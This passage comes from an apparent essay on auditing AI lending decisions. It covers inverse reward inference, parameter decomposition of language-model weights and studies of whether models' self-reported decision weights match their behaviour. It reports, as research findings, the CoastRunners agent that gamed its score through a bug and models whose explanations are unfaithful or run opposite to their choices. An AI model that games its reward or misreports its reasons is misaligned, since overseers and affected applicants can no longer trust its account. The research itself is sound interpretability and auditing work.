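\hat{\theta}_{\text{learned}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; D\big(\text{observed behaviour},\; F(\theta_{\text{fixed}}, \theta)\big)
$$

$D$ measures the mismatch between the two. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the special case in which the analyst fixes everything except the reward. She can also fix the reward at what she thinks the decision-maker ought to pursue and estimate how its behaviour falls short.

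In their example, Jarrett and colleagues learn three parameters of bounded rationality, the idea that decision-makers have limited knowledge and limited capacity to process it. Flexibility measures how readily a decision-maker departs from a default action to get a better result. Optimism measures how strongly the decision-maker's beliefs about the world lean in a favourable direction, which in medical diagnosis can mean treating tests as more informative than they are. Adaptivity measures how easily the decision-maker accepts surprising changes in their beliefs. A doctor with low adaptivity might stop testing too soon, even if they read every result correctly.

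In a simulation of the method, doctors diagnosed patients who were equally likely to be ill or healthy. The doctors lost 1 point for each test they ran, and each test was right 70% of the time. They gained 10 points for a correct diagnosis and lost 36 for a wrong one. The chance that a patient is ill is about 84% after two positive tests and about 93% after three. A neutral and adaptive doctor waited for three positive tests before declaring the patient ill. An overly optimistic doctor and a non-adaptive one both stopped after two.

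Inverse reinforcement learning couldn't distinguish these two doctors. The true penalty for a wrong diagnosis was 3.6 times the reward for a correct one, but the method estimated the ratio as 2.70 for the optimistic doctor and 2.60 for the non-adaptive one, each with a margin of about 0.3. An auditor using these estimates would have concluded that both doctors cared too little about mistakes, although both had the right goals. Inverse decision modelling identified the first doctor's optimism and the second's lack of adaptivity from 1,000 simulated cases. This is encouraging, but the researchers generated the behaviour with the same planner they fitted, so the test doesn't show how well the method performs when real decision-makers plan differently.

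Jarrett and colleagues also applied the method to records of 1,737 patients in a study of Alzheimer's disease, where the decision was whether to order an MRI scan. Optimism is the inverse of a coefficient, so a larger coefficient means less optimism. The coefficient was 3.86 for all patients, 602 for those with the genetic risk factor ApoE4, 921 for women and 2,265 for patients over 75. Doctors therefore appeared close to neutral with these three groups and more optimistic overall. Jarrett and colleagues note that this agrees with medical knowledge about who is at higher risk.

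Nobody knows how optimistic the doctors really were, so these figures can't be checked. They also depend on values the researchers fixed, which were a penalty of 1 point for each scan and a reward of 2.5 points for reaching more than 90% certainty. If doctors placed more value on certainty for patients over 75, that might have appeared in the estimates as a difference in belief. Jarrett and colleagues describe the learned parameters as an "as-if" interpretation of the behaviour and don't claim that they show what clinicians actually think. Freedman and Toni describe the priorities they estimated for language models in much the same way.

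### An agent with the opposite goal

The analyst has to fix something because behaviour alone places no restriction on the reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Their planner is simpler than that of Jarrett and colleagues because it takes only a reward and returns a policy.

Take a lender that sees two kinds of applicant and has the reward $R$ in this table. The last column reverses every sign.

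| Applicant | Decision | Reward $R$ | Reward $-R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely to repay | Lend | +1 | −1 |
| Likely to repay | Refuse | 0 | 0 |
| Unlikely to repay | Lend | −1 | +1 |
| Unlikely to repay | Refuse | 0 | 0 |

A rational lender with reward $R$ chooses the decision with the higher reward, so it lends to applicants who are likely to repay and refuses the others. An anti-rational lender with reward $-R$ wants to make bad loans, but it always chooses the decision with the lower reward. If an applicant is likely to repay, its reward is −1 for lending and 0 for refusing, so it lends. If an applicant is unlikely to repay, its reward is +1 for lending and 0 for refusing, so it refuses. The two lenders make the same decisions about everyone, although they have opposite goals.

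The same trick works for any planner $p$. If the anti-rational planner $-p$ does with each reward what $p$ would do with the opposite reward, then

$$
(-p)(-R) = p\big(-(-R)\big) = p(R)
$$

A third possibility is that the lender has no goal and just follows the rule. Its reward is zero for every decision, and its planner returns the same policy whatever the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann use this kind of planner to prove that any policy is compatible with any reward. They call this a "no free lunch" result, a name computer scientists use for proofs that a method can't succeed without assumptions.

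Some ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning are less serious than the one between goals and rationality. Doubling every reward, for example, changes neither the agent's decisions nor the order of its preferences. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. But the ambiguity between goals and rationality remains even when the observer knows exactly what the agent would do in every situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

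Preferring the simplest explanation does little to narrow the choice. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward adds only a short instruction, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. Given the lender's policy, a program can also easily construct the explanation in which the lender has no goals.

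They also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is probably more complex than the strange ones, because human biases are so numerous and detailed. This is the weaker part of the case, since a reasonable explanation could be very complicated and still be the simplest way to produce such complicated behaviour. The argument about reversed signs doesn't depend on this conjecture.

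### What modest assumptions can restore

Assuming that a decision-maker does better than chance at pursuing its goals is enough to rule out the explanation that a bank's software is trying to make bad loans and failing, which anyone defending the bank is unlikely to offer. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such minimal assumptions and enough data will allow analysts to infer the rest. They point out that people constantly infer one another's goals and often agree, so they must share assumptions they didn't learn from observation alone. Jarrett and colleagues likewise argue that an analyst has to make some assumptions but needn't assume perfect rationality.

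Analysts could also learn the biases from data. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) explores this approach. Armstrong and Mindermann describe one promising method, which starts with a nearly rational planner and adjusts it to fit a systematically irrational agent.

Irrational behaviour can be informative if the analyst knows what form it takes. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational agent moves away from a hole regardless of the rewards beyond it. An optimistic agent takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so its choice reveals which reward it prefers.

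A more realistic dispute than the one about anti-rational lenders would be between two plausible explanations. Suppose a loan earns the bank 1 if the borrower repays and loses it 4 if she defaults. In one district, 10% of borrowers default, so the average loan there earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, but the bank's software refuses everyone who lives there. The software might behave as if 30% of them would default, for an expected result of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. Or it might use the correct default rate but subtract a penalty of 1 for lending in that district, which gives 0.5 − 1 = −0.5.

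An auditor who assumes that the software's beliefs are accurate will report that it has a goal of avoiding the district. If she assumes instead that its goals are neutral, she will report that its estimate is mistaken. The bank would probably prefer the second assumption, because a mistaken estimate sounds less deliberate than a policy of penalizing the district.

In this case, testing loans with different terms could help her distinguish the mistaken estimate from the penalty. If a default cost only 2, the software with the mistaken estimate would calculate an expected gain of 0.1 and lend, while the software with the penalty would calculate an expected loss of 0.3 and still refuse. But this test assumes that the estimate and the penalty stay the same when the terms change, and that the software combines them in this way.

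*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) notes that the relationship between people's preferences and their behaviour is much more complex than the standard assumptions of perfect or randomly erring choice. A later mathematical analysis, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), found that even a very slightly wrong assumption about this relationship can produce very large errors in the inferred reward.

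The main problem for accountability is that the auditor's finding partly depends on an assumption she chose. She can't tell from the software's decisions whether she chose well, and the bank can fairly object that another assumption would have led her to clear it. She can't simply appeal to common sense either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures and individuals, and that people sometimes change their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. At a minimum, she should state which parameters she fixed and whether her conclusion changes under the assumptions the bank prefers.

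An auditor of software may be able to check records of what a system was trained to do, where a psychologist would have to assume a person's goal. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an AI system that learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. It never finished the course because it had found a bug that let it collect a high score by crashing round in circles. Someone who assumed that its goal was to finish the race would have judged it incompetent, but it was doing very well at raising the score it was trained on. A bank's training records could similarly show what its developers rewarded. They wouldn't prove that the software had learned to pursue exactly that, and they wouldn't show what default rate it implicitly assigns to the district.

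## Finding decision steps in a neural network's own weights

An auditor with access to a network's weights could test a mechanism claim directly if she could divide the weights into parts with separate jobs. She could then look for a part that counts missed payments, remove it and see what changes. Researchers have started to divide the weights of small language models this way. They have found parts with recognisable jobs and changed a model's behaviour by editing them, but they are still far from finding a step such as "weighs debt against income".

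### Why a neuron or a layer is the wrong unit

A single weight only sets how strongly one number affects another, so it means little without the weights around it. Many neurons are also hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. One cause is superposition, in which a layer performs more small computations than it has neurons. Bushnaq and colleagues describe a toy network that fits 64 such computations into layers of 21 neurons, with only one computation active at a time.

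Larger units have the same problem. Most language models are transformers, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words). In each layer, an attention block moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a block of neurons then processes the information at each token. The attention block has several "heads" that work in parallel, and researchers have usually studied them one at a time.

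In the second layer of the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, several heads attend to recent tokens, and a single piece of the weights that spans all of them is responsible. When the researchers removed this piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had been paying much attention to them. One of these heads gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, but it isn't simply a unit for looking back one word, because it also has other functions, apparently including keeping track of punctuation and line breaks.

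### Why the weights do not fix their own parts

The earlier matrix, which passes an applicant's income and debt along unchanged, splits equally well into an income part and a debt part or into a sum part and a difference part. All four parts are rank-one matrices, the simplest kind. A rank-one matrix $uv^\top$ measures how far the input points along a direction $v$ and outputs that amount along a direction $u$. The sum and difference axes are the income and debt axes rotated by 45 degrees. Any other rotation works too, so there are infinitely many ways to split the matrix, and its four numbers provide no basis for choosing one.

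We can use the inputs to choose between ways of splitting the weights, by preferring the one that needs the fewest parts for each input. In this table, income and debt are measured in standard deviations from the average.

| Applicant (income, debt) | Parts needed if we split by income and debt | Parts needed if we split by sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Income only | Both |
| (1, 1) | Both | Sum only |
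| (1, 0.5) | Both | Both |

Most real applicants probably resemble the last row, where counting parts doesn't help us choose between the two splits. The split into income and debt would need fewer parts if most applicants were unusual in only one of them, while the split into sum and difference would need fewer if income and debt always differed from the average by equal amounts.

### How parameter decomposition works

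Parameter decomposition applies this idea to a whole network. Bushnaq and colleagues write each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of rank-one subcomponents, plus a remainder $\Delta$ that training keeps small:

$$
W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta
$$

A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for superposition. Subcomponents that work together can be grouped into larger parameter components, although the researchers found most subcomponents understandable on their own.

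A second neural network then estimates how much the model needs each subcomponent at each token. Its estimate, the causal importance $g_c$, runs from 0 to 1. At 0, the researchers should be able to remove the subcomponent, wholly or partly, without changing the output. At 1, they shouldn't be able to remove any of it. To test the estimates, they multiply each subcomponent by a mask $m_c$:

$$
m_c = g_c + (1-g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1, \qquad W' = \sum_c m_c\,u_c v_c^\top
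$$

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0.2 can end up anywhere between 20% and 100%. The remainder also gets a mask and always counts as unneeded. Training adjusts the subcomponents and the second network together, with the goal of making the model's output with $W'$ nearly the same as with $W$, whatever the values of $r$. A penalty on importance keeps the number of needed subcomponents low.

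Removing all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents at once and checking the output is easier than testing every combination, but it can miss subcomponents that affect the output. Suppose one part of a lending network subtracts 10 points from the score for debt and another part adds them back. Removing both leaves the score unchanged, so neither seems to matter. Removing either one alone changes the score by 10 points, so a test of every combination counts both as important.

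The easier test would also let an analyst cheat by inventing parts for particular cases. With the income-and-debt matrix, she could keep the income and debt parts, add the sum part for applicants at (1, 1), and add the negative of the sum part to keep the total right. Applicants at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) would then need only one part each, which looks better than either genuine split. But if someone switches the supposedly unneeded income and debt parts back on for the applicant at (1, 1) and leaves the negative part off, the output is (2, 2) instead of (1, 1). At the extreme, the analyst could build a lookup table with one part for every training example. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that this can be done without looking inside the network.

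The network that estimates each subcomponent's importance is itself opaque. Its published dimensions imply more than 500 million parameters, about eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. But the auditor can check its estimates by removing the subcomponents it marks as unneeded and seeing whether the output changes.

### From attributions to worst-case removals

The first version of the method, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, used parts that were each as large as the whole network, so 100 parts took 100 times the memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes two other problems. The analyst had to choose in advance how many parts each input would use, and the method estimated each part's importance from gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change and are often a poor guide to the effect of removing the part.

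Their replacement used rank-one subcomponents and actual removals, with each $r$ drawn at random. It recovered the already known mechanisms of the toy networks they tested, including two networks that had been too hard for the first version.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied the random version to GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, using only two sentences, about Kobe Bryant playing basketball and Tiger Woods playing golf. They found 96 active subcomponents. Two were active only on Bryant's name and one only on Woods's, and suppressing these made the model much less likely to name the right sport. With the Woods subcomponent suppressed, the model still answered "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so they had found only the link from the name to the sport.

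They also warn that using so few examples is risky. Most of the network is idle on two sentences, and training can create a new computation in the idle parts that gives the right output more compactly than the original did. The analyst would then be explaining a computation added by her own training instead of the original one. Christensen and Smith reduced this risk by replacing only some of the layers at a time.

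Random removals also mostly test the average case. With hundreds of subcomponents, random draws will rarely hit the one combination that does serious damage. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, after training with random removals alone, an optimiser could choose masks that made the reconstruction worse than random. Their 2026 version, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition, therefore searches for the most harmful values of $r$ during training. It also penalises subcomponents that the model depends on very often, to separate unrelated jobs that have ended up in the same subcomponent.

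### How much of the model the parts explain

Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed 24 weight matrices of their 67-million-parameter model, all except those that convert tokens to numbers and back. They allowed for 38,912 subcomponents, and the model used about 10,000. Processing a token required 205 of those on average, or about 2%.

They then checked how well the model predicts text with only some of the subcomponents in place. The last column shows how far into training the original model was when it predicted equally well.

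| What remains of the model | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed subcomponents, with the others randomly weakened | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The model still works with only 2% of its subcomponents, but about as well as it did early in training. The subcomponents counted as necessary therefore leave out something that improved the model's performance.

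Worst-case removals do more damage, as measured by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give identical probabilities. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks, 3.8 after 80 steps and 40 after 320. Some combinations of supposedly unneeded subcomponents are therefore essential to the output.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't want complete robustness, because every idle computation adds a little noise, and a thorough enough search can remove just the pieces whose noise cancels out the rest. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough. A court applying *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* would have the same difficulty deciding whether a network "used" an applicant's debt record.

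### Comparison with transcoders

The main alternative to subcomponents is a transcoder, a substitute network that researchers train to imitate a layer. Only a few of its many units activate on each input, and each unit tends to respond to something recognisable. In a cross-layer transcoder, units can feed into several layers. As with a fitted decision model, a transcoder's parameters belong to the substitute. Subcomponents, by contrast, are pieces of the original weights, so any selection of them still runs on the original architecture.

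Bushnaq and colleagues replaced the neuron blocks in all four layers with each kind of description and compared the damage to the model's predictions. For a given number of active parts, the subcomponents did less damage than the transcoders under all three ways of counting parts. But the subcomponents had been trained to preserve the final output, and the transcoders to preserve each layer's activations. When the researchers gave both methods matching objectives, the subcomponents no longer had a clear advantage, although they still performed better on objectives they weren't trained on.

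To compare how easy subcomponents and ordinary transcoder units are to understand, the researchers showed a language model several texts that activate a given subcomponent or unit and one "intruder" that doesn't, and asked it to pick out the intruder. Subcomponents scored about as well as transcoder units once importances below 0.1 were ignored.

The methods differed most clearly in how many parts they found. Transcoders with more units still used nearly all of them, often by splitting one general unit into several narrow ones. When the researchers varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. An auditor using transcoders might therefore report one "debt" unit or ten, depending on the transcoder size she chose.

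### Two predictions traced through the weights

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The researchers looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that would preserve this prediction under worst-case removals and found a set of 150. They then traced influence backwards from the output and found two main routes. One uses attention in the last layer to carry information from "princess" to "lost" that the subject is female. The other responds to the verb "lost" and makes a pronoun more likely. Removing a single subcomponent on the first route changed the model's top prediction to "his".

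Leaving out the worst-case removals gave a much simpler account. Only six subcomponents remained, nearly all from the same two routes, and with these alone the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895. The six also produced "her" after "The lady lost". But this explanation can fail when the rest of the network varies. With the worst combination of other subcomponents switched on, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

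The six subcomponents promote "her", but the short account leaves out much of the network, which promotes or suppresses other words. An explanation of a loan refusal could fail in the same way if it named the parts that counted against the applicant but missed those that counted in the applicant's favor. Even the set of 150 was incomplete, since worst-case removals lowered the probability to 0.443.

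For "The prince lost", the researchers again found a short account with six subcomponents. When they ran the princess sentence with only those six, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model may default to male pronouns unless something contradicts them. An auditor would want to know this but couldn't learn it from the model's answers, which are right for both sentences. However, the suggestion rests partly on the six-subcomponent account, which also failed the worst-case test.

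The second case comes closer to a sequence of steps. Given an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", the model assigns the closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. The researchers kept 158 subcomponents for this case. Attention in the second layer brings information about the open bracket to the current token, which helps trigger a more specific search for an opening bracket in the third layer.

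Removing the second layer's attention outputs at that token cut the probability to 0.015, and removing the third layer's cut it to 0.02. Without the third layer's outputs, the model still predicted a bracket of some kind, and the probability of a round one rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The third layer's attention therefore seems to supply the information about which type of bracket is open.

A weaker test than worst-case removal would not have revealed the second layer's role. When the researchers dropped that layer's attention outputs from their 158-part account and kept only the remaining parts, the probability of the right bracket stayed close to 1, but under worst-case removals it fell to 0.021.

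### Editing the weights by hand

Someone who understands what a part does should be able to change it and predict the result. Bushnaq and colleagues tried this with emoticons. In the third layer they found six subcomponents that are active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in a smiley, but hardly active on colons elsewhere. They chose one and left its reading direction $v$ alone, so that it would respond to the same texts. They then replaced its writing direction $u$ with one that promotes the letter "o":

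$$
W' = W - u v^\top + u_{\text{new}}\, v^\top
$$

After the hand edit, the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. The researchers also trained small add-on matrices to produce the same change from examples. An add-on trained on 10 examples disturbed the surrounding text less than the hand edit did, but disturbed other text more. One trained on 947 examples disturbed both less than the hand edit did. The researchers say they cherry-picked the task because the model had a few subcomponents devoted to it.

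The edit supports a narrow claim about mechanism, that this subcomponent detects the start of an emoticon and affects what comes next. The better evidence for this claim is that the researchers predicted the edit's effect from what the subcomponent reads and writes. The change in behaviour is not enough on its own, since the add-ons also changed behaviour without anyone understanding the network. Christensen and Smith cite earlier research showing that people can edit a fact at a place where the network doesn't store it.

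### Decomposing only the part that matters

*Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) presents a method that splits only the mechanisms handling a chosen set of inputs into subcomponents. An auditor of lending software could therefore skip unrelated mechanisms, such as those that handle emoticons. The method leaves the rest of each weight matrix as one undivided remainder. This remainder stays on for other inputs, but the method tries to remove it on the chosen ones. Training also includes ordinary text to keep the subcomponents from interfering with the rest of the model.

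They tried this on the same four-layer model, with CSS, the code that controls how web pages look, as the target. It used about 7% as much computation as the full decomposition and produced 1,638 subcomponents. A model made of only these subcomponents behaved fairly similarly to the original on CSS, with a divergence of about 0.6. On every other language they tested, the divergence was at least 2, and in English the stripped-down model tended to repeat "the". One subcomponent was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python, so it evidently responded to more than the spaces.

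The researchers then studied how a 12-layer model completes two abbreviations common among Python programmers, "np" for the "numpy" library and "pd" for "pandas". They decomposed the model into 248 subcomponents, some of which were specific to one abbreviation. Removing the subcomponents specific to an abbreviation erased that completion and left the model almost unchanged on other text. When the researchers trained the decomposition on only the two prompts, without ordinary text, every subcomponent they removed had heavy side effects.

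Vigouroux and Sharkey then took two pairs of subcomponents, each with one specific to numpy and one specific to pandas, and swapped the writing directions within each pair. After the swap, the model completed "import numpy as" with "pd" and "import pandas as" with "np", and its predictions for most other text hardly changed. They had picked the pairs in advance and tried no others. The swap is stronger evidence than the emoticon edit because it was less likely to succeed by chance and because the training never rewards subcomponents for behaving sensibly after a swap.

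The study also gives reason to worry about the full method. When researchers decomposed the four-layer model twice from different random starting points, the best-matching subcomponents had an average similarity of only 0.48 in what they write and 0.51 in what they read, where 1 means identical. Two targeted decompositions of the numpy and pandas prompts agreed much better, particularly in what they read. A mismatch can have several causes, but an auditor who repeated the full procedure might well name different parts of the same network. (Other researchers have proved that several circuits can explain one behaviour.)

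Redundancy is another problem. If a network detects missed payments in two places, either one alone may be enough to reproduce the decision, so the decomposition could keep one and put the other in the remainder. Vigouroux and Sharkey think their version may be more prone to this than the full one.

### Tying parts to activations

Cao and colleagues worked with larger models by relaxing the requirements. Each of their weight parts switches on together with one activation feature, a pattern in the network's activations that tends to have a recognisable meaning. The parts only have to reproduce the output of the matrix under study, which is much easier to train for than preserving the whole model's output. Cao and colleagues also tested requiring the parts to sum to the original weights and the unneeded parts to be removable in any combination, but dropped both requirements after finding mixed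 or negative effects.

On one matrix from Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, a language model identified the intruder among their parts 62% of the time. It did so 20% of the time for the adversarial method, the rate expected from guessing. The tokens that activated their parts also overlapped much less. The adversarial method seems to have failed altogether on this matrix, and adding the local objective improved its results but still left them worse than theirs.

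These scores show that the parts are easy to recognise, but not that the network needs them. Some better evidence comes from a task that other researchers had already mapped, in which a model must identify who received something in a sentence with two names. Without using their results, the method found parts that match known steps, such as detecting a repeated name and copying the other name to the output.

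Cao and colleagues also propose a score for whether one part passes information to another. The score is how strongly the first part writes when the second is active, multiplied by how closely the first part's writing direction aligns with the second's reading direction. They use this score to rank possible connections, then test selected ones by other means.

### How far this is from "weighs debt against income"

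To support that claim, an auditor would need to find parts that respond to debt, parts that respond to income, and a place where the two affect the decision in opposite directions. Current methods might find the first two, but people or language models label the parts by looking at examples, and their labels can be wrong. One subcomponent on the "her" route was active on female names but also in various other contexts, some of which seemed to be scientific, so an auditor who had seen only the names would have mislabelled it.

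The word "weighs" is harder to justify. Bushnaq and colleagues stress that their diagrams show how strongly one part influenced another on a particular input, but not the function that connects them. Suppose an applicant earns £20,000 and owes £10,000, which we write as 2 and 1. One network scores her with a ratio and another with a weighted sum:

$$
s_1 = -10 \times \frac{\text{debt}}{\text{income}}, \qquad
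s_2 = 2.5 \times \text{income} - 5 \times \text{debt}
$$

The researchers' influence measure multiplies each input by its gradient, which gives −5 for debt and +5 for income in both networks. But if her income rose to £40,000, she would gain 2.5 points from the first network and 5 from the second, and she couldn't tell from the diagram which to expect. Bushnaq and colleagues have begun to study how subcomponents combine when the network does more than add them, but they call their results preliminary.

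Lending may also suit the method less well than language does. Parameter decomposition depends on most parts being inactive on any given input. That is plausible for text, where few tokens relate to emoticons, but debt and income probably matter for almost every loan applicant. Most applicants would then be like the one at (1, 0.5), for whom both ways of splitting the matrix need both parts. Later steps in the network might still give a reason to prefer one split, but none of these studies tested the method on a network that makes loan decisions.

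Size may not be the main obstacle to decomposing a network that reads only a table of finances, since the credit-scoring network that Hoadley's colleague built was far smaller than the language models researchers have already decomposed. Size is a much bigger obstacle if the bank uses a leading language model to read applications. Vigouroux and Sharkey expect that fully decomposing such a model would require scaling up by several orders of magnitude, with no known mechanisms to check the result against. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on networks' internal mechanisms, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn that the gap between models' abilities and people's understanding of how they work may widen as models grow.

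## Comparing a model's stated reasons with its recovered weights

If the bank's software is a language model, an applicant or an auditor can ask it why it refused a loan. The answer will be fluent, but it is useful only if it describes what drove the decision. An auditor who has estimated decision weights from the model's choices can check the answer against those weights, as Freedman and Toni did.

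The test's reliability depends on how accurately the weights are estimated. Freedman and Toni found that, 61% of the time, the attribute a model named was the one their fitted formula identified as the driver, but some of the mismatches could have come from the formula. Other researchers have reduced this problem by training models to decide according to weights the researchers chose.

### Faithful and grounded reports

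In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) distinguish two properties of a self-report. A report is faithful if it matches the model's behaviour, and grounded if it arises from the process that produces that behaviour. They use "introspection" only for reports that are both.

Suppose a lending model's stated reasons include missed payments as a major factor, and the fitted weights show the same. The model may have learned from articles about credit that lenders care about missed payments, and it might give the same reasons however it treated the applications. In that case, its report would be faithful but ungrounded. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that a model can correctly describe itself as transformer-based because its developers trained it to, without inspecting itself.

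*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) counts a report as grounded only if changing the internal property would change the report. The bank could apply this criterion by retraining its model to ignore missed payments and then asking for its reasons again. The report would change along with the decisions if it were grounded. Otherwise, it might stay the same and become false, which is a risk for any bank that updates its software.

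A report can also depend on a model's internal state and still misdescribe it. In some experiments, researchers add a pattern that stands for a concept to a model's activations and ask whether the model detects any tampering. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards the concept. The four models they tested often reported tampering in those trials too, so they seem to have detected something unusual without being able to identify it.

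### Training models on random preferences

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters. Macbeth always chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. Each character had five random weights between −100 and 100, one for each attribute of the options, and preferred the option with the higher weighted sum. The training data included 50 choices per character but not the weights. Common sense would not help in guessing the weights, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

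The researchers then fitted a logistic regression to each model's new choices. The fitted weights correlated 0.84 with the target weights for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked each model how heavily it weighed each attribute. The model couldn't see its earlier choices, so it couldn't infer the weights from them.

The reported weights correlated 0.54 with the fitted ones for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the researchers asked the original models, which hadn't learned the characters' preferences, the same questions, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01. The trained models' reports therefore reflected something acquired in training. But a correlation of 0.54 means the reports account for only about 29% of the variation in the fitted weights, which would be a weak basis for telling an applicant why she was refused.

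After the researchers trained the models on accurate reports of the weights for half the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75. The training also helped with 100 new characters, for whom the models had only their own assumptions about what each would prefer. The correlations for these characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

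The result for new characters is closer to the bank's situation, since nobody deliberately sets a deployed model's decision weights. It is also harder to interpret. A model's untrained assumptions about what people want probably resemble common sense, so a good guess could be mistaken for self-knowledge.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect. Training on the choices may instead have disposed the models to report the matching weights without introspecting. Singh and colleagues would call a report introspective in the strong sense only if the model's states caused it and the model also represented those states as states. They point out that a simple rule could print "my activations were altered" whenever some number passed a threshold, and be right every time without monitoring itself in that sense. A refused applicant probably needs only that the stated reason depend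 on the real one, not this stronger kind of introspection.

### Reports that lag behind decisions

Atkinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models from the Qwen3 family so they could also examine the models' parameters. They trained adapters, small add-on matrices that change a model's behaviour without altering its original parameters. For each character they compared three sets of weights: the target weights $p$, the weights $\hat p$ estimated from the model's choices, and the average weights $\tilde p$ it reported.

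$$
\text{decision performance} = \text{corr}(\hat p, p), \qquad \text{faithfulness} = \text{corr}(\hat p, \tilde p)
$$

With 100 characters and a 32-billion-parameter model, decision performance was already 0.82 at an early checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training), but faithfulness was only about 0.25. By a later checkpoint, decision performance had risen to 0.92 and faithfulness to 0.83. The researchers had trained the model only on decisions, not on reports.

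A bank that fine-tunes a model on its past lending decisions could therefore get a model that follows its policy well but explains it badly. Testing the decisions wouldn't reveal the bad explanations. Reasoning before answering may help keep explanations faithful. When the researchers turned it on at the test stage, faithfulness stayed comparatively high throughout training, but they did this for only one training run.

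A model can get a high faithfulness score even if it reports the wrong sign for a factor, because a correlation doesn't change if every reported weight is too high by the same amount. Suppose the weights recovered from a lending model's choices are +40 for income, −20 for debt and −60 for missed payments, and the model reports +90, +30 and −10. The correlation is 1, but an applicant who relied on the reported weights would wrongly conclude that her debt had helped her. An auditor should therefore also compare the signs.

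Smaller models' reports were less faithful. All the sizes from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters learned to make the decisions about equally well, but those with 4 and 8 billion had clearly negative faithfulness. Their reports tended to run opposite to their choices, which would mislead anyone who believed them more than random answers would. Atkinson and colleagues can't explain this, but they speculate that these models stored the preferences only in later layers, in a form that produces unfaithful reports.

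The researchers speculate that a model can report its preferences only if it stores them early enough in the network for its existing mechanisms for putting things into words to use them. They base this on experiments in which they removed the 32-billion-parameter model's adapter layer by layer and checked when its choices and reports stopped following the target. Removals began to affect the later training checkpoint five to six layers earlier in the network than they did the previous one.

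They tested this on a 14-billion-parameter model with 40 layers, whose reports hadn't been faithful when they trained all its layers. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports markedly more faithful. Training only later layers gave faithfulness near or below zero, so the improvement didn't come merely from having a smaller adapter. This experiment is better evidence than the comparison between checkpoints because the researchers controlled where the model could store the preferences. It doesn't explain why the preferences move to earlier layers during ordinary training.

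The main pattern only partly carried over to Google's Gemma-4 models. The faithful 31-billion-parameter model also stored its preferences early, but its reports didn't lag behind its decisions during training.

### Looking for a shared cause in the weights

If a report and a decision have the same cause, they should depend on many of the same weights. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues made 32 pairs of adapters. Both adapters in a pair learned the same new character from the same data, but one was attached to the early checkpoint and the other to the late one. All 64 adapters made decisions well. Faithfulness was below 0.3 for those on the early checkpoint and above 0.9 for those on the late one.

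The researchers gradually turned up each adapter from off to fully on, and used gradients to estimate how much each of its outputs affected the model's predictions. Doing this for decisions and then for reports gave two lists of importance scores, $a_{\text{dec}}$ and $a_{\text{rep}}$. They compared the lists using cosine similarity:

$$
\text{similarity} = \frac{a_{\text{dec}} \cdot a_{\text{rep}}}{\lVert a_{\text{dec}} \rVert \, \lVert a_{\text{rep}} \rVert}
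$$

An adapter with only three outputs might have importance scores of (4, 3, 0) for decisions. If the scores for reports are also (4, 3, 0), the similarity is 1. If the report scores are (0, 0, 5), the similarity is 0. Report scores of (0, 3, 4) give a similarity of 0.36, even though the output that matters most for reports has a score of 0 for decisions.

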